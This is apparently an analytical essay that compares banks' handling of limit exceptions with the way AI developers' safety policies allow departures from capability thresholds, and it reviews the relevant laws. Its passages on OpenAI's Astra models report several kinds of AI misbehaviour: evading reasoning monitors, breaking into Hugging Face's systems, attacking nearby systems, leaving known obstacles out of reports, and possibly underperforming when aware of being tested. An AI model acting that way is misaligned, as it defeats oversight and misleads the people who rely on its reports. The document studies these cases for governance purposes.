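Any one of these exceptions would look reasonable on its own. Across all of them, the desk spent 36 of the 144 days between 12 January and 5 June above its limit, asked for more room after the first request, and returned below its limit eight days late after the third. The time above the limit is worth calculating as well as the number of requests, because one three-month exception may matter more than four one-week exceptions.

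The bank should count all of the bond desk's requests, whatever the limit, and all requests to exceed the same type of limit, whichever desk made them. Both counts should cover the past twelve months, so that they don't reset every January. If a desk splits a request into smaller ones, they count as one larger request. An extension counts as a new exception, since otherwise a desk could extend one exception indefinitely without adding to the count.

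Each entry should also show the exposure as a percentage of the original limit, so that a series of small increases is as visible as a single large one. The equivalent at NASA would have been to compare each joint with one in which no gas touched the O-rings.

The register has to include exceptions that went well, near misses, and requests that the approver refused. A register of failures alone would repeat the mistake of Challenger's managers, who looked for an effect of temperature only among the flights with O-ring damage. The risk function should keep the register and close an entry only with evidence that the exposure is back under the limit. If an entry stays open for a long time, the risk function should send it to someone more senior rather than close it.

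### Renewals and the choice they force

Each renewal should need a more senior approver than the last, even if the amount is small enough for the original approver to sign off. Someone who approved the first exception has a stake in believing it was safe, and will find it awkward to refuse the same request a month later. A new approver can ask why the desk needs the exception again. In the register above, the first request went to the desk's risk officer, the second to the chief risk officer and the third to the board's risk committee.

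If NASA had used this rule, Mulloy could have signed the first waiver in July 1985, but Aldrich would have had to sign the second in August and Moore the third in October. They might have signed, since headquarters heard a detailed account of the damage that August and let the flights continue. But they would have known that a constraint existed, and they would have had to put their names to waiving it. The approval system also has to enforce the rule, so that the launch or the trade can't go ahead without the higher signature. NASA already required Marshall to report constraints upward, but that requirement failed because it relied on Marshall to comply.

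Eventually there is nobody more senior to ask. Before that point, the organisation should set a number of exceptions after which it will not grant another. It then has to choose between changing the limit openly and stopping the activity. For risks that it can estimate, it can work out the number from the total chance of a severe loss that it will accept in a year:

number of exceptions = ln(1 − acceptable yearly chance) ÷ ln(1 − chance per exception)

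If the acceptable chance is 3% a year and each exception carries a 1% chance, this allows three exceptions a year. At 0.1% per exception it would allow 30, though the organisation might choose a lower number because 30 exceptions suggest that the limit is wrong. Where nobody can estimate the risk with confidence, as with Challenger's seals, two or three is a sensible maximum.

Suppose the bond desk makes a fourth request in September. If the bank wants to allow it, the people who divide its risk appetite must first consider a permanent limit of $12m and demand the same evidence as for any other increase. If they refuse the increase, the desk turns the client down or buys only as many bonds as fit within $10m. If they haven't decided by Thursday, the $10m limit still applies. At NASA, changing the limit openly would have meant writing a requirement that allowed hot gas to burn through the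 first ring, which might have been harder to sign than another waiver.

A fixed number of exceptions has drawbacks. A desk with only three might ask for a larger exception than it needs, or hold back a sound request in March to save one for December. The bank might also raise a limit permanently to avoid refusing one good trade, leaving the desk with more room all year. Measuring the time spent above the limit reduces oversized requests, and independent review of permanent increases reduces those made for a single trade. Some good trades will still be lost, but for small risks that are easy to reverse, the bank can allow enough exceptions that this rarely happens.

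A market shock can also make every desk use up its allowance of three exceptions in a week. When dozens of requests have the same cause, the bank should review the limits together and make one decision with one expiry date, instead of granting exceptions desk by desk.

### A badly set limit or a badly behaved unit

Repeated requests may mean that the limit is wrong, that the unit is careless, or both. The two counts in the register give a first indication of which. If five of six desks have asked to exceed limits that the bank calculated in the same way, the calculation is probably at fault. If the bond desk has asked to exceed its limits on VaR, on single borrowers and on hard-to-sell bonds, while similar desks have stayed within theirs, the desk is more likely to be at fault.

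The desk's conduct during earlier exceptions is further evidence. A desk with good habits but an outdated limit asks before it trades, gives accurate estimates, and gets back under the limit on time. A badly behaved desk tends to ask after it has bought the bonds, change its reason from one request to the next, and get back under the limit late. Profits are poor evidence, because a few exceptions can succeed even when the risk of failure is high.

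The bank can test the limit by asking risk staff who haven't seen the requests to set one from scratch. They would need to know the desk's current business, the division's total and the losses the bank could bear, but not the desk's recent VaR, which would lead them to copy what the desk already does. The old limit was too low if they arrive at about $12m, but if they arrive at $9m, the requests were a warning about the desk.

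When a limit is wrong and a unit has also misused it, the bank should deal with the two problems separately. Ina Drew may have been right that JPMorgan's $5m limit was out of date. The people responsible for the limit could have replaced it, and the bank could still have held her office to account for exceeding it for months without permission. If a bank raises a limit and overlooks the breach, its desks learn that ignoring a limit is a quick way to get a higher one. The next head of the desk will have the same trouble if the bank punishes the breach but leaves a bad limit in place.

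## Where AI developers' policies allow departures from capability thresholds

Under AI developers' policies, people inside the company judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. If both judgments favour the company, it can proceed with the model without anyone having to request or record an exception. Approvers reading these policies should therefore look for judgments that can take the place of an exception.

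The most detailed text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026. It seems to be the latest version, although Anthropic was considering another update in November to preserve human control over how it develops models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make most of the decisions under it. Anthropic also has a board and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors.

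A departure can enter this policy in five places:

| Entry point | Governing words | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that a threshold is crossed | The threshold is met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Finding that safeguards suffice | A developer "should make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely | The same two people |
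| Trusted users | "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" | The policy names nobody |
| Competitors and marginal risk | Delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | The same two people, plus the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Amendment | Changes are "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT" | The board |

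### Whether a threshold is crossed

Much can depend on how a developer defines a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the second, AI capabilities improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the best sustained rate it has seen without that help. For the second case to count, automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

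Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples its computing power and triples the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81. More generally:

improvement in a year = normal yearly improvement ^ speed-up

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then examined a private version of the report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the private report's figures implied a speed-up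 of 1.97. In the example above, a speed-up of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold improvement instead of an 81-fold one.

Nobody can measure progress precisely enough to separate those two numbers. METR later estimated a speed-up of about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. But after reading her colleagues' findings in November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. When the evidence is this close to the threshold, the safeguards that apply can depend on who decides whether it has been crossed.

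On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, which the policy permits because the test covers doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect". In a safety document published a day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true.

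The announcement counts in Anthropic's favour, since the company could have kept arguing that 1.97 was below 2. But a company about to sell shares has other reasons to disclose a risk. Outsiders also can't check the finding properly, because METR had to leave Anthropic's forecasts for future models out of its published assessment.

Anthropic took a more useful approach in February 2026, under an earlier version of its policy, which required a written case about the danger of misaligned models once a model crossed a research threshold. The company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out involved "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. A developer has much less to gain from finding that a model is below a threshold if it applies the next level of safeguards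 whenever it is unsure.

### Whether the safeguards suffice

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls required at each capability level. The company now considers such lists too rigid for future models, and instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic is keeping its existing protections for these models and expects to meet this standard, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

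It makes sense to ask for an argument because a fixed list of controls can become obsolete within months, and a developer could complete every item while leaving an obvious way around them. But judgments of whether an argument is strong can change with the pressure to release. An auditor can easily spot a missing control but may have trouble telling a weak argument from a strong one. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment.

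The closest equivalent to an ordinary exception clause covers safeguards that Anthropic has already described in a risk report. The company will either follow that description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It should try hard to ensure that ongoing changes don't significantly increase risk, but this expectation doesn't cover temporary changes.

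If Anthropic turned off part of its monitoring for three weeks to fix a technical problem, its policy would allow this without a named approver, an expiry date or a compensating control. Risk reports come out every three to six months, so the public might learn of the gap long after it had closed. A bank with similar rules would let the bond desk exceed its limit and disclose this in the next half-yearly report. Anthropic may well have stricter internal rules, but the published policy doesn't commit it to them.

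### Exemptions for trusted users

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that check conversations and block dangerous ones, to stop people from getting help with weapons. The classifiers also block some legitimate work. For example, a vaccine researcher may need more detailed answers about a virus than Anthropic would want to give everyone. The policy therefore allows exemptions for trusted users.

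These exemptions began with the second version of the policy, in October 2024. Models on general release still had to withstand intensive attempts to get around their safeguards. Anthropic would instead rely on access controls and monitoring when models were used internally, for safety testing or by sufficiently trusted customers. In plans it published at the time, Anthropic said it would assess each partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of the partner's work, and called this vetting a "compensating control", a term a bank might also use.

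Vetting protects less well over time, because new employees may join the laboratory or a thief may steal a researcher's password. The published policy sets no expiry date for an exemption and no limit on how many users can have one. Small risks from many exemptions add up, as they do with a bank's exceptions, so whoever approves the next one should know how many are already open.

Employees are also trusted users. Anthropic recommends that all AI developers put strong controls on internal use once AI can automate research, covering everyone up to the chief executive, but it does not promise to do all of this alone.

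### Competitors and marginal risk

An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains three commitments that depend on its competitors. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
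| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safeguards, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up. The policy leaves it free to pause in any circumstances, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider doing so, but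 pausing is then at its own discretion and an approver can't enforce it.

Marginal risk gives a developer a more general reason to go ahead. Suppose that existing AI systems create a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a new model would raise this to 2.1%. Its developer can argue that holding the model back would remove only about a twentieth of the total. If ten developers each used this argument to release a model that added 0.1 percentage points, the chance would rise to 3%, even though each decision had looked minor. A bank avoids this by capping its total exceptions, but no AI developer controls the total across the industry.

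If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies even partly on an argument about marginal risk, its report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how much the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of going ahead, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

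The second rule is the policy's strongest check on a departure, since the trustees don't profit from the release. But it applies only if marginal risk played a "major" role in the decision, and the policy doesn't specify who decides that. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about interpretation, so an officer who thought the Trust might refuse could avoid seeking its approval by describing the comparison with competitors as a minor factor. Anthropic could fix this by letting the Trust decide whether its approval is needed.

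### Approval and external review at Anthropic

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft a risk report, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The draft and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. Unless marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Trust receive the report only after these two have approved it.

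The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports of violations. This gives one person a clear duty to make the policy work, but the officer may have to judge complaints about their own decisions. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff report to other people, including a board member if the complaint is about the officer. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report, so it would be hard to hide a serious disagreement from all of them.

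External review is compulsory in two situations. The first is when the Trust asks for it, a power the Trust gained in April 2026. The second is when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions go that far.

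Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, and can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They also shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation. These conditions guard well against choosing reviewers who would lose too much by refusing.

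But reviewers only comment on the report, which Anthropic sends them within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic says that it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

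METR's review shows that outside access is valuable but can come late. It appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it assessed. Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information, and METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had "complete independence" to reach its own conclusions, but also that "we redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

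The compulsory rule became harder to apply in November, when Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold. The rule covers reports on a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 does not. Under a literal reading of the rule, a heavily redacted report on that model might not need an outside reviewer. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic lists external review among its plans for this threshold, but it explains in a footnote that the list is an overview and creates no additional plans. The Trust could settle the matter by asking for a review.

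### Amending the policy

A developer can also change the threshold or the safeguards that the threshold requires. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company publishes each new version of the policy and a record of the changes by the day the version takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

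The Trust has to approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but Anthropic's board can delete that requirement from the policy after only consulting the Trust. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has tried this, and the Trust's power to appoint directors would give it some protection. Still, the requirement would be a stronger check if the board couldn't remove it without the Trust's consent.

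Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some versions tightened the policy, such as the April 2026 amendment, which let the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Others narrowed what a safeguard or threshold covers. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its security standard to a model, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the people the standard had to protect against. It argued that the relevant dangers came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, and that only a few employees could steal one.

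Anthropic changed its automated research threshold twice in 2026. In April it clarified that the threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it excluded cases in which progress would have slowed without AI. For example, if AI tools double a developer's pace while a chip shortage halves it, the developer progresses at its normal rate. Under the July wording it hasn't met the threshold, even though it would be moving half as fast without AI.

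Anthropic argues that the trend in such a case might just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. The definition is reasonable, but the company adopted it a week before the date by which METR thinks it may already have crossed the threshold. As with JPMorgan's new VaR model, a company can adopt a better measure just when the old one is becoming inconvenient. The people who approve such a change should see the result under both definitions. If the old wording would have required stronger safeguards, they should decide separately whether to drop them.

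Changing a policy after failing to follow it raises a similar problem. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four small shortfalls, including finishing a set of tests three days late. The new version of its policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said this would prevent rushed work, which is plausible, but the extension was about 30 times as long as the delay.

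Anthropic is more transparent about its safety goals. It publishes them in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't achieve it. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of goals that the company has completed or changed. One entry records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. A similar page for deviations from its safeguards would work much like an exception register.

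### The February 2026 rewrite

The largest amendment replaced Anthropic's central promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. A footnote already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, but the default was to stop.

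Version 3.0 reversed this. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the entire industry would have to do to keep risk low. It cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic argues that AI risk is a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice depends on what the others do. If a careful developer pauses and the rest continue, the public still faces the risk from the others' models. The developers with the weakest protection then set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

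In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a waiting period of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, while its CEO, Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Critics reply that others had relied on the original promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argues that breaking the promise makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. In a second post, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and most of it depends on what the company considers a strong argument.

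The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, is more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It values the new reports and roadmaps but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

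The disagreement is partly about what a promise to stop achieves. If it affects only the company that makes it, Anthropic's argument is fairly strong, because competitors would soon take its place. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's policy also helped persuade OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and that American states then wrote the idea into law. A company that stopped at a threshold would also give regulators and competitors evidence that the danger was serious. Nobody knows how large that effect would be, because no leading developer has tried a long pause.

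Anthropic at least changed its limit openly and before it needed to, which is better than keeping a strict rule and waiving it for each new model. But approvers now have fewer definite requirements to enforce. Under the old policy, someone who objected to a release could point to a required safeguard that was missing. Now they have to show that the argument for the release is too weak, and the people who approved that argument decide whether the objection is right.

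### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separates advice from decisions more clearly. The April 2025 version, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it would rewrite, defines two levels of dangerous capability. Models with "High" capability need safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability also need them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. A board committee on safety and security oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

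The advisory group is roughly equivalent to a bank's risk function, but its members work for the leaders they advise. The framework would be stronger if the board committee automatically received every recommendation that leadership rejected. American banks must similarly tell their boards when the risk function and the chief executive disagree significantly.

OpenAI's clause on competitors sets conditions that Anthropic's does not. OpenAI may reduce its required safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can reduce its safeguards, although the limit loosens whenever a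 less careful competitor appears. Anthropic's clause has no such limit but requires approval from people outside management, and a good clause would include both.

Google DeepMind compares its models with what it calls critical capability levels. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one can't go on general release until a corporate governance body, one of Google's internal councils, has found the case for its safety adequate. A revision in September 2025 extended the review to some large-scale internal uses. The February version also said that Google DeepMind's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic made its own plans conditional in much the same way a year later.

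Meta's February 2025 framework includes marginal risk in the threshold itself. A model reaches the highest level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of several catastrophic scenarios. If people could already do this with other tools, the model would not cross the threshold, so Meta would not need to invoke a clause about competitors. Meta would stop developing a model at the highest level, and would not release one at the next level down until safeguards had reduced the risk. A leadership team makes these decisions after reviewing the residual risk.

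| Developer | Who decides | Effect of weaker safeguards elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Can justify going ahead, with approval from the board and Trust if this plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | Can reduce safeguards, with public notice and a floor |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | May affect whether it adopts its planned measures |
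| Meta | A leadership team | Can keep a model below the threshold |

None of the four policies gives anyone outside the company a veto. Anthropic's Trust comes closest, because its trustees own no shares in the company, but they are part of Anthropic's own governance.

### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer can show that it complies by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed and Meta refused to sign. A company that signs must set criteria in advance for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria. Otherwise it must take further measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

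The code also requires companies to divide responsibility for these risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, which correspond roughly to a bank's board and its three lines. The company still decides whether to accept a risk. It has to report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office and, in many cases, bring in external evaluators, but neither has to approve the decision. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or recall a model, though it would usually do so after the company has made its decision.

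California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must publish any material change, with an explanation, within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation. Making an exception to a published limit without disclosing it is therefore riskier for a company than openly amending the policy. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to make a strong argument is harder to break than a promise to use a particular control.

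The legal duty may not apply to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that outsiders read most closely. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and addresses requirements such as California's in separate compliance frameworks. A departure from the policy would break the law only if it also violated a compliance framework or made one of the company's public statements misleading.

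New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law is closer to California's, which emphasizes publishing a framework and reporting incidents. Illinois will also require audits from 2028. The prospect of an audit may make executives more careful, but by the time an auditor discovers that a company ignored its own framework, the model will often have been in use for months.

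None of these laws requires a developer to get outside approval before it makes an exception to its own threshold, whereas a nuclear plant that wants to run for an extra day without a pump has to persuade the NRC first. The laws require the company to write its rules down, and they let regulators act if it ignores them.

Amodei has proposed something closer to the nuclear arrangement. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation. According to WPXI, these include mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and blocking the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a law would apply to every developer in the country at once, which would answer much of Anthropic's collective-action argument, though not its worry about developers abroad. Lawmakers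 would still have to decide who could grant exemptions, because developers would request exceptions to a national threshold too.

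## Handling an exception to a capability threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI have each missed or had trouble meeting a requirement in their safety policies. Neither seems to have published a formal exception. Instead, they have reported shortfalls afterwards, rewritten requirements, judged that they complied, or held a model back.

| Event | What it was | Who decided | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
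| Anthropic discloses four shortfalls, October 2024 | Breaches, followed by a policy change | The board approved the new policy | Anthropic's own account |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | Policy change | The board | The old and new wording, and the reasons |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Compliance, in OpenAI's judgement | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group | Published test results and some outside evaluations |
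| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A refusal to release | Presumably the same leadership | A brief explanation |

### Anthropic's shortfalls and its security standard

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed three shortfalls besides the tests that finished three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without amending the policy. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish a sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy.

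These were breaches, since Anthropic doesn't describe anyone permitting them beforehand. An exception would have suited the late tests. The team could have asked for three more days to improve its methods and promised not to train a much larger model in the meantime. The three-month interval would then have applied again to the next round. Anthropic instead doubled the interval for every later round.

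The longer interval may still have been right. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. If so, the limit was badly set and needed a permanent change. The weak testing techniques are more worrying than the delay, because a model that performs below its real ability can appear to be under a threshold. Anthropic thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models, but outsiders couldn't repeat the tests to check.

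The May 2025 change concerned the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect against "sophisticated insiders". These are people who have access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request it temporarily. The standard still had to protect against employees without such access.

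Outsiders could compare the two versions and judge Anthropic's reasons, but they could not tell whether the company would have met the old wording. They therefore could not know whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding a shortfall. They would have learned more from a temporary exception, because the company would have named the missing protection and given a date for finishing it.

### OpenAI's Astra models

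OpenAI treats a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached it. In one test, Astra had taken over a well-protected web browser and run commands on the computer hosting it. OpenAI released the model two days after the announcement.

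OpenAI presented this as compliance with its framework, which requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both during development and before release. It had delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its protections, and it limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack nearby systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

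Less reassuringly, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

It is hard to say whether all this meets the standard of "sufficiently". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared developers' policies in late 2025 and found that OpenAI's framework contained only illustrative examples of safeguards. The framework sets no required refusal rate, so 91.5% could count as a pass or a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave outsiders some independent evidence from evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, but OpenAI's leadership decided what the evidence meant.

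Checking whether OpenAI complied during development is even harder. A developer usually discovers that a model has crossed a threshold by testing it, and by then the model already has the ability. On 7 August, OpenAI began to apply its new monitoring whenever Astra used software tools, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If Astra could already mount such attacks in July, it was above the threshold without that safeguard for some time, and nobody had approved this.

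In a similar case in July, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. An exception procedure would not have helped, since nobody thought an exception was needed.

#### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on staying within its task, getting permission for its actions and communicating with the user (UA.News, *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*). OpenAI gave up a planned release to enforce an internal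 standard of behaviour, not a capability threshold.

OpenAI's brief explanation left out how far the model had fallen short, so it is hard to tell whether the next model met the same standard. Seven weeks later the company published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and it was also Critical in cybersecurity. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of behaviour but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. GPT-6.1 had a similar problem, though GPT-6.2 Astra's may have been much milder.

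Outsiders may soon be able to check more. In November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations, including METR and Apollo, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. But Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Researchers interviewed for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and only some of them can talk to staff. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

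### What carries over from banking

Much of a bank's procedure for exceptions doesn't depend on the kind of risk. An AI developer can also require approval from someone other than the requester, write down the conditions, set an expiry date and record the outcome. The parts that rely on measurement or money will be harder to adopt.

Developers have no equivalent of a bank's daily VaR figure, so they have to judge a model's abilities from tests that can disagree. In OpenAI's own tests of biological abilities, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some and slightly better on others, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model did worse when it recognised that it was being tested, a problem banks don't have when they price a bond. The explanation is only a guess, but OpenAI found more signs of such recognition than in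 the previous model.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits in December, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a limit. A numerical limit would make it harder to argue that a model is just below a threshold. But OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published so far.

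A second difference is who pays for mistakes. If the bond desk loses $5m, the loss comes out of the bank's capital, so its shareholders bear it. A developer can't hold enough capital to cover a pandemic, and most of the victims would have no connection to the company. Suppose that an early release earns a developer $50m and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1tn of damage. The expected damage is $100m, so the release isn't worth it. But a company worth $200bn can lose at most $200bn, so its own expected loss is at most $20m, and the release looks profitable to the company.

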